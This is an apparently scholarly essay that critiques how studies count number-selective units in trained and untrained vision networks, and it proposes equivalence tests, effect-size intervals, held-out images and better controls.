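The reviewer also asked for effect sizes, in particular eta squared, the share of the variation in a unit's responses that the number of items shown accounts for. The researchers replied that average eta squared across all selective units fell from 0.25 to 0.08 as the sample grew from 5 to 100 images per cell. They promised to include effect sizes in the paper, but the published version has none.

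Part of that fall would occur even if the units' real responses to number stayed the same. Averages from few images are noisy, and this noise raises eta squared. For a unit that does not respond to number at all, eta squared averages about 0.06 at 5 images per cell and 0.003 at 100. The reported average is inflated further because it includes only units with a significant effect of number. At 5 images per cell, a unit usually needs an eta squared above roughly 0.12 to reach significance, while at 100 images about 0.006 is enough.

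The remaining 0.08 is too large to be noise, so the responses of these units did vary with number. But it is unclear which units these were. The published paper reports no selective units in the object-recognition network at 100 images per cell, so the average at that sample size must come from another network or from units selected with a smaller sample. The reply also gives no effect sizes for stimulus set or the interaction, which would show how much the responses also depended on appearance.

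Three of the reviewers objected to the paper's positive claim that the number-trained network had learned to subitize, or recognise very small numbers at a glance. One pointed out that the altered images differed from the training images only in the size of the items, and asked what would happen if shape, density or contrast changed. Another wanted to see natural images. In its summary decision, NeurIPS recommended accepting the paper for its first half but called the second half overclaimed. It proposed the more modest claim that this network copes better with altered images when the numbers are small. The published version makes roughly that claim, but about networks of this kind in general.

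Zhang and Wu replied that the critique also applies to studies of real neurons, because these use the same ANOVA. This is a fair point, and the samples in such studies can be much smaller. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, a study of crows, required at least three correct trials per condition. With four numerosities and two kinds of display, a neuron could have as few as 24 trials. A difference of half a standard deviation between the two kinds of display would then be significant only about 7% of the time. Many neurons may have had more trials, which would make such a difference easier to detect.

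### Later evidence

Nasr and Nieder, members of the original team, did not see the same decline when they returned to the subject. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021), they reported about 10% selective units at 40 images per cell, but they tested only five numerosities and added random noise to the units' responses, which makes small effects of appearance harder to detect.

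Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) ran the closest later replication, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*. They suspected the fall might have a different cause. The original network had learned from colour photographs, and black-and-white dots may have been too unfamiliar for its number units to respond reliably. They therefore replaced the dots with computer-generated images of everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts, and used these for both training and testing.

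Their networks had the same eight-layer design as the original. One type learned to name the objects, another to report how many there were, and a third to do both. The researchers trained each type four times. For the ANOVA, they used 16,000 test images, 1,000 for each of the sixteen numerosities, in three sets:

- In the first set, the objects shrank as their number rose, so that the total area stayed constant. The training images were of this kind.
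- In the second set, the same objects appeared without this adjustment.
- The third set contained ten objects that the networks had never seen.

Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 147 (0.39%) passed in the object-trained network, 19 (0.05%) in the number-trained network and 71 (0.19%) in the network trained on both tasks. All three counts are lower than the 369 expected by chance in a layer of units whose responses depended on neither number nor stimulus set. This was true even of the networks trained on number, so unfamiliar dots do not explain the low counts in large samples. The three-part rule should produce this result when appearance has a small effect on nearly all units and the sample is large enough to reveal it.

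The number-trained network of Brandes and colleagues had almost no selective units, whereas about 60% of the units in Zhang and Wu's number-trained network still passed at 100 images per cell. The difference probably comes from the training images. Zhang and Wu trained their network on all three stimulus sets that they later compared in the ANOVA, but Brandes and colleagues trained theirs on only one, so it had never learned to treat the other two the same way.

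The networks trained on number classified it fairly well despite having so few selective units. Brandes and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0.06 for guessing among sixteen classes. On new images of the familiar kind, the number-trained network scored 0.64 and the network trained on both tasks scored 0.69. Both did worse on unseen objects, but their averages over the three sets were still 0.57 and 0.59. The researchers conclude that these networks represent number in a distributed way.

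Zhang and Wu also trained classifiers on each layer's responses, and in the object-trained network these performed poorly at every layer. This result supports their conclusion about object recognition much better than the count of selective units does, because it measures whether a classifier can recover number from the whole layer.

Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), however, in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, tested trained vision networks with realistic artificial scenes and found information about number that held up across different objects and backgrounds. According to Brandes and colleagues, units that had passed the test with dot images could not be used to identify number in these scenes better than chance, and excluding selective units made the classifier more accurate. Brandes and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree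 about object-trained networks because their own task was harder, with sixteen closely spaced numbers instead of the earlier study's six widely spaced ones.

Cho and colleagues, who do not cite Zhang and Wu, compared AlexNet before and after training on photographs. The share of selective units fell from 7.7% to 5.7%. But the accuracy of a linear classifier that used the whole layer to identify the exact number of dots, from 1 to 30, rose from 21.4% to 29.2%. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

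## Tests that do not reward small samples

The three-part rule accepts a unit if the test finds no significant effect of stimulus set, which is easy to achieve with few images. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers often make the same mistake of concluding that an effect is absent because a result is non-significant.

One solution is to claim instead that number has at least a certain effect on a unit and that appearance has at most a certain, much smaller effect. This may well be true, whereas it is almost certainly false that appearance has no effect at all on a unit in a trained network. With enough images, a researcher can usually determine whether the new claim holds.

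### Measuring the size of an effect

The common effect sizes for ANOVA all compare sums of squares (SS). The table gives them for unit A, the invented unit that passed the old rule with twelve images. Its sums of squares were 48 for number, 3 for stimulus set, 0 for the interaction and 8 for error, for a total of 59. Its error mean square (MS) was 1.

| Measure | Formula | Number | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
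| Eta squared | SS effect / SS total | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Partial eta squared | SS effect / (SS effect + SS error) | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Omega squared | (SS effect − degrees of freedom × MS error) / (SS total + MS error) | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Cohen's f squared | SS effect / SS error | 6.0 | 0.38 |

Eta squared for set is small here partly because number accounts for so much of the total variation. Partial eta squared leaves out the other effects, and by that measure set explains 27% of the remaining variation. Cohen's f squared expresses the same information as a ratio. Its true value is the variance of the effect divided by the error variance, so the set effect of "1% of the error variance" in the earlier power calculation is an f squared of 0.01.

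The noise that raises eta squared in small samples also raises partial eta squared and f squared. For a set effect with a true f squared of 0.01, the formula in the table gives 0.019 on average at 7 images per cell and 0.011 at 80. Omega squared subtracts the amount that noise is expected to add. With the same correction, f squared is the effect's degrees of freedom times (F − 1), divided by the total number of images. This lowers unit A's set effect from 0.38 to 0.17.

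A corrected estimate can still be far off for any one unit, so it needs a confidence interval. A 90% interval can be calculated from the known distribution of the F ratio at each possible true effect. Its upper end is the true effect at which an F as low as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. Its lower end is the true effect at which an F as high as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time, or zero if an F that high would occur more often than that even with no effect. For unit A's set effect, the interval runs from 0 to about 1.0, so the effect could be absent or could vary as much as the error does. The old rule accepted this unit as unaffected by stimulus set.

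### Testing that an effect is small

An equivalence test has three steps:

1. Before looking at the data, choose the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Compute the 90% interval for the unwanted effect.
3. Accept that the effect is negligible only if the whole interval lies below the limit.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which researchers tire one of two groups by making them carry heavy boxes, and want to show that this did not also change their mood. They decide that a difference of less than half a point on the mood scale would not matter. With 15 people in each group, the difference is −0.32 and its interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and differences well beyond half a point. With 200 people in each group and the same difference, the interval shrinks to between −0.498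 and −0.142, which shows that mood did change, but by less than half a point.

Campbell and Lakens (2019), in *Can we disregard the whole model?*, work out the corresponding test for ANOVA. Its p-value is the probability of an F ratio as low as the observed one, or lower, if the true effect were exactly at the limit. They applied it to a trial with 4,580 students in three groups, which tested whether people report a different change in their drinking when they know that the study is about alcohol. An ordinary test gave p = 0.61, which does not by itself show that the effect is negligible. Group membership explained 0.02% of the variation, and the equivalence test rejected an effect of 1% or more with a p-value of about one in a billion.

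Campbell and Lakens derive the test for one factor and independent observations. In a number experiment, the test for each effect must use that effect's partial effect size and the error degrees of freedom from the two-way ANOVA. The test assumes equal variance in every cell, an assumption many rectified units violate. For one-factor designs, Campbell and Lakens recommend a version that allows unequal variances.

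Requiring a large effect of number reverses the comparison, so the whole interval for number must lie above a stated minimum. A unit qualifies if it meets this requirement and its intervals for set and interaction both lie entirely below their limit. It fails if the interval for set lies entirely above the limit. If that interval includes the limit, the unit is undecided, a category the old rule doesn't have. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a similar procedure, three-sided testing, to determine whether an effect is below, within or above a range of negligible values.

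The new rule also allows a correction for the number of units tested. A stricter threshold makes it harder for a unit to qualify in an equivalence test, unlike in the old rule's set and interaction tests. A researcher can use the largest of a unit's three p-values as the p-value for the whole rule, then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across the layer.

### One unit under both rules

Suppose a unit has an f² of 0.25 for number, 0.01 for stimulus set and 0 for their interaction. Number accounts for 25 times as much variance as stimulus set, and most researchers would probably want such a unit. In this example, the new rule requires a number effect above 0.10 and set and interaction effects below 0.025, each tested at a 5% error rate. The intervals in the table assume an F ratio equal to its average, and the percentages are approximate.

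| | 7 images per cell | 20 images per cell | 80 images per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F for set | 2.7 | 5.8 | 20.2 |
| 90% interval for the set effect | 0 to 0.043 | 0.003 to 0.025 | 0.006 to 0.016 |
| Old rule: F for set must be below | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| New rule: F for set must be below | 1.1 | 5.7 | 34 |
| Unit passes the old rule | 83% | 41% | under 0.1% |
| Unit passes the new rule | 5% | 41% | 97% |

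With 7 images per cell, the old rule nearly always accepts the unit. The new rule hardly ever does, because the sample is too small to exclude a set effect above the limit of 0.025. With 80 images per cell, the old rule rejects the unit because the set effect is highly significant, while the new rule accepts it because there is now enough data to show that the effect is below the limit.

The interaction test contributes a good deal to the low figure for small samples because its 30 degrees of freedom make its estimate noisy. Even though this unit has no interaction, a test with seven images per cell would show that the interaction is below 0.025 only about 22% of the time. With 20 images per cell, this rises to 75%.

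With 7 images per cell, a unit with a set effect of 0.05, twice the limit, would pass the old rule about 12% of the time and the new rule less than 1% of the time. More images would make it even less likely to pass the new rule.

Researchers studying number units have been slow to change their method. Brandes and colleagues (2025) and Cho and colleagues (2026) still counted selective units with the three-part rule.

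### Choosing the limit

One objection is that the 0.025 limit is arbitrary. If the limit were 0.01, the unit's true set effect, the unit would pass only about 5% of the time at any sample size. Someone could therefore choose a strict or generous limit depending on whether they dislike or like a finding.

The old rule also has a limit, which depends on the sample size. With 7 images per cell, a unit fails if its estimated set effect, corrected for noise, is above about 0.022, and with 80 images per cell the limit drops to about 0.002. Nobody chose these limits for reasons related to number, and laboratories with different sample sizes apply different standards without saying so.

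Researchers can justify a limit in several ways. Campbell and Lakens chose 1% of the variation partly because earlier authors had called effects of this size trivial. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes other methods, including small telescopes, a method for replications that sets the limit at the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For the design of Nasr and colleagues, that is a set effect of about 0.018. This method shows whether the original experiment could have detected the effect, but the limit depends on how many images Nasr and colleagues used.

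A limit can also come from theory. The chapter describes a study that found women's faces become redder during the fertile phase of their cycle. Under one hypothesis, this change is a signal to men, but it was too small to see with the naked eye, so it could not be one.

For number units, a limit on the interaction can be derived from a rival explanation, in which a unit's response is proportional to the logarithm of the dots' total edge length. This length is proportional to the number of dots in the standard set and to the square root of that number in the area-and-density set. Over these two sets, the variance of such a unit's interaction is one ninth of the variance of its number effect. To exclude such units, a rule must therefore limit the interaction variance to less than one ninth of the number-effect variance.

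The fixed limit of 0.025 does this only for some units. An edge unit with a number effect of 0.25 has an interaction of 0.028 and should fail, but one with a number effect of 0.15 has an interaction of 0.017 and can pass. A better rule would require the set and interaction effects each to be less than a tenth of the number effect. A simple, cautious test is to check that the upper ends of their intervals are below a tenth of the lower end of the interval for number. With 80 images per cell, the example unit would typically have a number effect of at least 0.22 and a set effect of at most 0.016, which is about 7% of 0.22.

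A ratio is also harder to manipulate. An experimenter could push a set effect below a fixed limit by making the images more varied or adding noise to the responses, because both raise the error variance. But this would shrink the number effect by the same factor, so the ratio would stay the same. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* also advises avoiding standardised limits where possible, because the standard deviation has to be estimated from the same data.

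Whatever limit a study uses, it can report how many units qualify at several values, so readers who prefer a stricter limit can see how many remain.

### Tuning curves made from noise

If a researcher groups units by preferred numerosity and then averages their responses to the images used to group them, the curve has to peak at that numerosity, even if the units respond only to chance differences between images.

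The table shows three invented units whose true average response is 5 for any number of dots. In the first batch of images, all three happen to respond most to four dots.

| | 2 dots | 4 dots | 6 dots | 8 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit C | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Unit D | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Unit E | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average, same images | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Average, new images | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

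The peak disappears with new images. Averaging over more units would make the false peak look more convincing, because the error bars would shrink while the peak remained.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call an analysis circular if it uses the same data to select measurements and to draw conclusions from the selection. They simulated 500 neurons with random responses to four conditions and grouped the neurons by the condition with the highest response. The group averages appeared to show strong and highly significant tuning. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues do not think all of these papers reached false conclusions, since the distortion may be small or may not affect the main claim.

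Selecting units with an ANOVA first does not prevent the problem, because a test for any difference between conditions favours units whose noise resembles such a difference. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn against treating this kind of selection as safe.

The averaged curves of Nasr and colleagues decline gradually on either side of the peak, which this sorting cannot produce from pure noise. The program draws separate images for each numerosity, so noise at six dots is unrelated to noise at eight, and sorted noise gives a single raised point with a flat line on either side. Something that changes steadily with number must therefore have affected the responses, although it could have been edge length or another property of the images.

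A gradual decline is weaker evidence in studies that sort units by the shape of their curves. In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues assigned each of 500 random response patterns to the most similar of seven smooth curves. The average of each resulting group also looked smoothly tuned. A study that fits a bell curve to each unit and keeps the best-fitting units runs a similar risk.

An averaged curve can have a real decline on both sides of its peak even when no single unit's curve does. Suppose one unit responds to five increasing numerosities with 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and another with 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. A little noise could make the middle value the highest in both. Their average is 2, 2.5, 3, 2.5 and 2, which peaks in the middle, but neither unit is tuned to the middle number. Showing individual curves alongside the average would reveal this.

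Held-out images solve the selection problem. The researcher uses one batch of images to select the units and find their preferred numerosities, then generates a new batch to plot the tuning curves and estimate the effect sizes. A brain-imaging laboratory has to set aside part of its data to do this, whereas a researcher testing a network can generate more dot images.

The selection must not use any of the held-out images. Kriegeskorte and colleagues illustrate this with brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects in two tasks. They used all the scans to choose locations where activity differed significantly between any two combinations of task and object category. They then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified the task with more than 90% accuracy, and the same procedure did about as well on random numbers. When they chose the locations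 without the test scans, accuracy for the task fell to the chance level of 50%. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75%, which was still significantly above chance.

### Other methods

A permutation test replaces the theoretical distribution of F with one made from the data. To test for an effect of number, a researcher shuffles the numerosity labels within each stimulus set, recomputes F, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an F at least as large as the real one. The test assumes that the images would be interchangeable if number had no effect, but it doesn't require normally distributed responses, so it is useful for units whose responses are often zero. The interaction is harder to test, because freely shuffling the labels also removes the main effects.

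Permutation tests do not solve the sample-size problem, because they also become more sensitive as images are added. If they replaced the ANOVA in the three-part rule, selective units would still disappear. They are better suited to testing the number effect and to checking a whole analysis for circularity. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend running every stage, including selection, on random data, but caution that passing this check does not prove the analysis sound.

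Regression can separate a unit's response to number from its response to particular visual properties, rather than comparing whole stimulus sets. DeWind (2019), in *The number sense is an emergent property*, reported that the responses of some units in a network trained on object recognition varied with the number of dots but not with their size or spacing. Size combines the area of one dot with the total area of all dots. Spacing combines the area of the field containing the dots with how sparsely they fill it. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* describes how to construct images in which number, size and spacing vary independently on logarithmic scales.

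*Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* used such images to ask people and networks which of two pictures had more dots, and a regression estimated how much each of the three properties influenced the choices. The same method can be applied to a unit:

response = a + b × log number + c × size + d × spacing + error

If size is the logarithm of one dot's area plus the logarithm of the total area, a unit that follows the logarithm of total area has equal coefficients for number and size. For a unit that follows the logarithm of total edge length, the number coefficient is three times the size coefficient. A unit can therefore have a large number coefficient without being selective for number. The coefficients for size and spacing must also be small, and showing that they are requires an interval and a limit, as in the ANOVA.

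The regression also assumes that the response rises or falls steadily with the logarithm of number. If a unit is tuned to a number in the middle of the range, its response rises and then falls, so its number coefficient can be close to zero. The model would miss these units, which are the ones Nasr and colleagues were looking for, unless it had a separate term for each numerosity or allowed for a curved relationship.

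How well a regression can separate the effects of number from those of other visual properties depends on the images. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* measured how visual properties changed with number in five commonly used kinds of dot display. In displays with constant total area, the area of a single dot had a correlation of −0.89 with the logarithm of number. A regression on these displays alone could hardly separate the effects of dot area and number, because the correlation would make the variance of each estimated coefficient nearly five times as large.

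A selectivity index is simpler. One common form takes the difference between a unit's highest and lowest average responses and divides it by the sum of the two. The result is 0 for a unit that responds equally in every condition and 1 for a unit that responds in some conditions but not in others. The index makes sense only if responses cannot be negative. It also does not account for how strongly the unit responds or how much its responses vary. Averages of 0.02 and 0 give the same index, 1, as averages of 20 and 0, so the index is unreliable for rectified units that are nearly always at zero.

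The index also rises with noise, because it uses the highest and lowest of several averages. Suppose a unit does not respond to number and its responses have a standard deviation of half their mean. With sixteen numerosities and three stimulus sets, its index would be about 0.19 at 7 images per cell and 0.06 at 80. Choosing the highest and lowest conditions on one batch of images and computing the index on another removes this bias, but the index still measures only differences between numbers, so it must be paired with a separate measure of how much the unit responds to appearance.

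## What an untrained network controls for

A sound test can show that a unit is selective, but not why. If units in an untrained network of the same design pass the same test, learning cannot be the reason. They pass because of the architecture, some property of the images, or chance.

Zhang and Wu, Cho and colleagues, and Nasr and Nieder all found more number-selective units without training on photographs than with it. In Nasr and Nieder's study, these units made up 16.91% of the layer without this training and 10.47% with it. For other concepts, trained networks can have more selective units. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, a randomly initialised AlexNet had substantially fewer category-selective units than trained networks.

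Comparing trained and untrained networks helps show whether training produced the units, but not whether the units are selective. Zhang and Wu took the untrained result to mean that the test is flawed. Other researchers take similar results to mean that real selectivity can exist before learning. The comparison cannot show which interpretation is right, because any fault in the test affects both networks. For example, if a unit can pass the test by responding to the total edge length of the dots, it can do so with or without training.

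If the same share of units passes the test before and after training, training may still have changed which units pass. Suppose 10% of a layer's 37,632 units pass each time. They could be the same 3,763 units, but if passing after training were independent of passing before, only about 376 units would pass both times.

### Kinds of control

Researchers use the word "untrained" for several different networks, and some controls involve training of another kind.

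| Control | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own starting weights | The exact weights from which training began | Everything training did |
| New random weights from the same distribution | The architecture and the starting procedure | Training and the particular draw |
| Random weights from another distribution | The architecture | Training, and often the scale of the weights |
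| Permuted trained weights | The weight values in each layer | Their arrangement |
| Training on shuffled labels | The images and the training procedure | The link between image and label |
| Training on another task | The architecture, and sometimes the images | What the network has to learn |

A network's own starting weights are the closest match to the trained network, and the only control that lets a researcher follow individual units through training. Cho and colleagues trained 20 AlexNets and tested each before and after training. Drawing new weights from the same distribution shows how much the share of selective units depends on the random starting weights, which a single untrained network cannot show.

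Zhang and Wu drew weights from distributions they chose, including a uniform one between −0.1 and 0.1. According to Nasr and Nieder, the network's actual starting weights follow the Xavier rule, which uses a narrower range in layers with more connections. In this network, the rule gives a range of about ±0.046 in the first layer and ±0.0125 in the last. Zhang and Wu's uniform distribution was about twice as wide as that in the first layer and eight times as wide in the last.

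Permuting trained weights avoids this mismatch. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet and found that 9.58% of the units in the last convolutional layer were number-selective. Such units can therefore exist without the learned arrangement of weights. The abstract does not give the share before shuffling, so it is unclear whether that arrangement increases or reduces their number.

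A permuted network is also not quite untrained, because it keeps the weight values that training produced. If a few very large weights help units pass the test, the permuted network still has them, whereas a network with its original starting weights might not. Some shuffles also preserve more than the weight values. A first-layer filter whose weights add up to zero does not respond to an evenly lit area. Shuffling within each filter preserves that property for grey images, but shuffling across the whole layer destroys it.

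Training on shuffled labels is meant to separate the effect of learning about objects from the effect of training itself. Cho and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels of the 1.28 million training photographs to the wrong images and kept the same wrong labels throughout training. The network was trained on the same photographs by the same procedure as before, but the labels were unrelated to what the photographs showed.

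Training on shuffled labels damaged the information about number that the untrained network already had. The linear classifier identified the exact number of dots 21.4% of the time before training, 29.2% after normal training, and only 4.9% after training on shuffled labels, which is little better than guessing. Normal training therefore adds about 8 percentage points to the untrained network's accuracy. Using the shuffled-label network as the baseline makes the gain appear to be 24 points, but most of that difference comes from the damage done by training on shuffled labels.

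Training on other tasks helps to separate the effect of seeing photographs from the effect of what the network has to learn about them. Cho and colleagues trained five AlexNets to recognise how far a photograph had been rotated, and the classifier's accuracy averaged 25.1%. For five others trained to give similar responses to two altered versions of the same photograph, accuracy averaged 21.4%, no better than without training. This suggests that seeing photographs does not by itself make exact number easier to read out.

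### Scale, normalisation and silent units

In a network made up only of weighted sums, rectification and pooling, the scale of the weights has no effect on which units the ANOVA selects. If every weight in one layer doubles, all later responses double as well. Both mean squares in each F ratio become four times as large, so the ratio stays the same.

The scale of the weights matters when the network also contains terms that do not grow with them, such as biases. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. If the weights are small enough, the bias determines whether the unit responds, whatever the image shows.

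The network of Nasr and Nieder contains another example, in a step that divides each response by

(2 + 0.0001 × the sum of squared responses in about 15 neighbouring feature maps)^0.75

If the neighbours all have a response of 1, the sum in brackets is 2.0015, and the step essentially divides everything by a constant. If they all have a response of 100, the sum is 17, and the result depends heavily on the neighbours' activity. With weights as large as Zhang and Wu's, responses could grow from layer to layer until they reached that size. The control would then perform a different calculation from the trained network, even though the architecture is the same.

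In a second abstract from the 2020 meeting, Song, Baek and colleagues report drawing random weights from the distribution of a trained AlexNet's weights. The number of face-selective units dropped abruptly when they reduced the variation to 52% of the original. Shrinking all the weights equally could not do this in a network without biases, so some other property must have stayed fixed while the variation shrank. One possibility is the average weight, which may have been slightly negative. With less variation around that average, most weighted sums would be negative, and rectification would turn them into zeros.

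Standard initialization rules are meant to prevent such problems by setting the spread of the weights separately for each layer. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* uses such a rule to control the strength of signals from layer to layer, and *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* also uses a standard method.

The scale of a network's responses can distort a classifier's accuracy even where it cannot affect the ANOVA. Cho and colleagues trained their classifiers on raw responses, with the same learning rate for every network. A classifier that learns in small steps may learn little from very weak responses, even if they contain the information it needs. In an untrained ViT-B/16, a vision network that uses no convolutional layers after its first step, the classifier identified the exact number of dots only 5.9% of the time, compared with 21.4% in AlexNet.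 But a different classifier could tell which of two images had more dots 96.8% of the time, compared with 93.2% in AlexNet. The tasks differ, but the ViT's responses clearly contained information about number, and the low score may be due more to the first classifier than to the network.

Batch normalisation, the rescaling of the sums before rectification, creates a further difficulty. During training, it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images. Afterwards, it normally uses averages stored during training, which an untrained network lacks. In PyTorch, the software Nasr and Nieder used, the stored values start at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the step leaves the sums practically unchanged.

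A researcher can instead compute the values from the dot images. The step then works, but each response depends on the other images in the batch, which violates the ANOVA's assumption that the images are independent. In a permuted network, the stored averages are a problem because they belong to the old arrangement of the weights. Nasr and Nieder do not state which values their untrained network used.

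The choice can change how many units are silent, meaning they output zero for every test image. In a deep network with random weights, different images tend to produce similar activity patterns in the late layers. A unit's sum is then positive for nearly all images or negative for nearly all, so up to about half of the units may be silent. Subtracting each feature map's average sum over the dot images would make most of the silent units active.

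Silent units cannot pass the ANOVA, but they still count in the total. If half of the units in Nasr and Nieder's untrained networks were silent, the selective units would be 16.91% of the layer but about 34% of the active units. A study should therefore report how many units respond to the test images, and give the selective units as a percentage of both the whole layer and the responding units.

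### The zero experiment

Nasr and Nieder later tested whether any units in the 2019 network were tuned to zero. They showed it 600 images with 0 to 4 dots, in three stimulus sets similar to the original ones. Each of the 15 combinations of numerosity and stimulus set had 40 images.

An image of no dots is just a dark background, so all 120 empty images were identical. Without added noise, every unit would have responded identically to all of them, leaving three of the fifteen cells with no error variance. The researchers therefore multiplied the output of every convolutional unit by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. This hardly affected object recognition accuracy, which was 48.6% with the noise and 49.9% without it.

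After training, 3,939 units (10.47%) passed the three-part rule, and 20% of these responded most to the empty image. On average, these zero-preferring units responded more to one dot than to two, and more to two than to three. Nasr and Nieder took this gradual decline as evidence that the units represent zero as the smallest number rather than merely detecting an empty image.

The stimulus sets cannot fully support that interpretation. Total dot area in the area-and-density set is the same for one to four dots but necessarily zero when there are no dots. Adding the first dot therefore changes both number and area in every set. The decline from one dot to three is better evidence, but total edge length increases over that range in both the standard and the area-and-density sets. A unit suppressed by edges could show the same decline.

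The researchers ran the experiment on untrained networks 100 times, with new random weights and images each time. On average, 6,364 units (16.91%) passed, and 32.6% of these preferred zero. Preferences were skewed towards the two ends of the range, which suggested that many units simply responded more, or less, as dots were added.

The trained network showed some of the same skew. Of its selective units, 20% preferred zero and 29.7% preferred four, so about half peaked at one end of the range. An even spread over the five numerosities would put 40% of units at the two ends.

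The preference for zero may also depend on details of the untrained network. In a network without biases, a completely black image gives a response of zero in every unit, and multiplying by noise does not change that, so no unit could respond most to the empty image. About a third of the selective units did, so something constant must have driven them, such as a bias, a background that was not numerically zero, or batch normalisation computed from the dot images.

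Nasr and Nieder also reported that responses varied much more before training. The average standard error of the normalised responses was 0.35 in the untrained network and 0.043 in the trained one. They concluded that training makes the representation of number more mature and more biologically relevant.

The paper does not state whether these standard errors describe variation between units, images or repetitions. The untrained results come from 100 networks and the trained results from one, so if the larger standard error includes variation between networks, the two are not comparable.

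The normalisation also makes the standard error harder to interpret. If the individual responses all lay between 0 and 1, the standard error of three of them could not exceed 0.33, yet the reported value is 0.35. The researchers describe averaging the units' responses first and then rescaling each averaged curve to run from 0 to 1, which divides the standard error by the curve's original range. A value of 0.35 could therefore reflect either of two real differences from the trained network, more variable responses or flatter averaged curves.

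### Silencing the zero units

To find out whether the zero-tuned units mattered, Nasr and Nieder trained a classifier to name the number of dots from the responses of the trained network's selective units. It was right 84.6% of the time on new images, where chance was 20%. They then silenced all the zero-tuned units during testing by setting their responses to zero, and the classifier became significantly worse at recognising empty images. Silencing as many randomly chosen units with other preferences had no effect on this. When they silenced all the units that preferred a particular number from one to four, the classifier became worse at recognising that number.

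This shows that the classifier relied on the zero-tuned units to recognise zero, but it doesn't show whether the network itself uses them. Even for the classifier, the random silencing was milder than it looks, because about 790 units preferred zero, and silencing that many of the other 3,150 left three quarters of those others working.

Setting the responses to zero removed useful evidence and also gave the classifier misleading evidence. A zero-tuned unit responds less as the number of dots rises, so a response of zero resembles the response to several dots. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiments by replacing the variation they wanted to remove with its average. For comparison, they removed an equally large but randomly chosen part of the variation.

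Nasr and Nieder describe the silencing experiment only for the trained network, so it provides no evidence about whether training made the zero-tuned units more useful. To test that, they would have had to train a classifier on the untrained network's selective units and silence those that preferred zero.

### Ten per cent or almost none

Nasr and Nieder's 10.47% at 40 images per cell is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wu's results, in which the share for the trained network fell from about 2% at 20 images per cell to zero at 80. Nasr and Nieder do not cite Zhang and Wu. No published study appears to explain the discrepancy, but the experiments differed in several ways that could matter.

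One is the number of numerosities. The power to detect a difference between stimulus sets depends on the total number of images. At 40 images per cell, five numerosities give 600 images and sixteen give 1,920. In Zhang and Wu's design, 600 images would be only 12 or 13 per cell. In the illustration from the discussion of larger samples, where stimulus set had an effect of 1.6% of the error variance, about 5.6% of units would pass with 600 images and under 0.1% with 1,920.

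The noise is another possible explanation. If it doubled the error variance in the same illustration, the predicted share at 600 images would rise from 5.6% to about 10%. Nobody has reported how much the noise added to the error variance, so this shows only that an explanation of this kind could work.

The stimulus sets were also more alike than those from 2019. The empty images were identical in all three sets. A single dot had a radius of 18 pixels in the standard set and must have had a radius of about 20 in the area-and-density set, compared with 7 and 20 in the 2019 images. The standard and area-and-density sets therefore showed almost the same picture for two of the five numerosities, zero and one.

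Nasr and Nieder also tested numbers from 0 to 30 and found 9.3% of units selective, which seems to rule out the range of numbers as an explanation. But the main text does not give the number of images per cell for that test. If there were again 40 per cell, the total was large enough to reveal small effects of stimulus set, and the noise becomes the most likely explanation. If the total was again about 600, the smaller sample could account for much of the difference. To check this directly, one could test the same network on images of one to thirty dots, with and without the noise, at every sample size from 5 to 100 images per cell.

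### Comparing whole curves

Comparing a trained and an untrained network at a single sample size can be misleading, even when both receive the same number of images. The test may detect the effects of stimulus set with fewer images in one network than in the other, so the shares of selective units fall at different rates as the number of images grows.

The table shows two invented layers tested with sixteen numerosities and three stimulus sets. In the untrained layer, 24% of units respond strongly to number, and their set effect is 2% of the error variance. In the trained layer, 12% of units respond strongly to number, and their set effect is 0.5% of the error variance. None of these units has an interaction between number and stimulus set. The table leaves out other units that pass the test by chance.

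| Images per cell | Untrained layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |
| 20 | 2% | 9% |
| 40 | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 80 | under 0.1% | 1% |

Training appears to have removed number units when the test uses 5 images per cell, but to have created them when it uses 20. The full curves show that fewer units respond to number after training, but those that do are less affected by appearance. The trained and untrained networks should therefore be tested at a range of sample sizes, with the same numerosities and stimulus sets. Estimates of the effects of number and appearance would show the difference more directly.

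### Networks as the unit of comparison

The units in a layer share weights, inputs and a single training history, so they are not independent observations. Treating them as independent makes the difference between 3,939 and 6,364 selective units, out of 37,632 in the layer, about 26 standard errors, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. To test a claim about what training does, each network should count as one observation, and Nasr and Nieder tested only one trained network.

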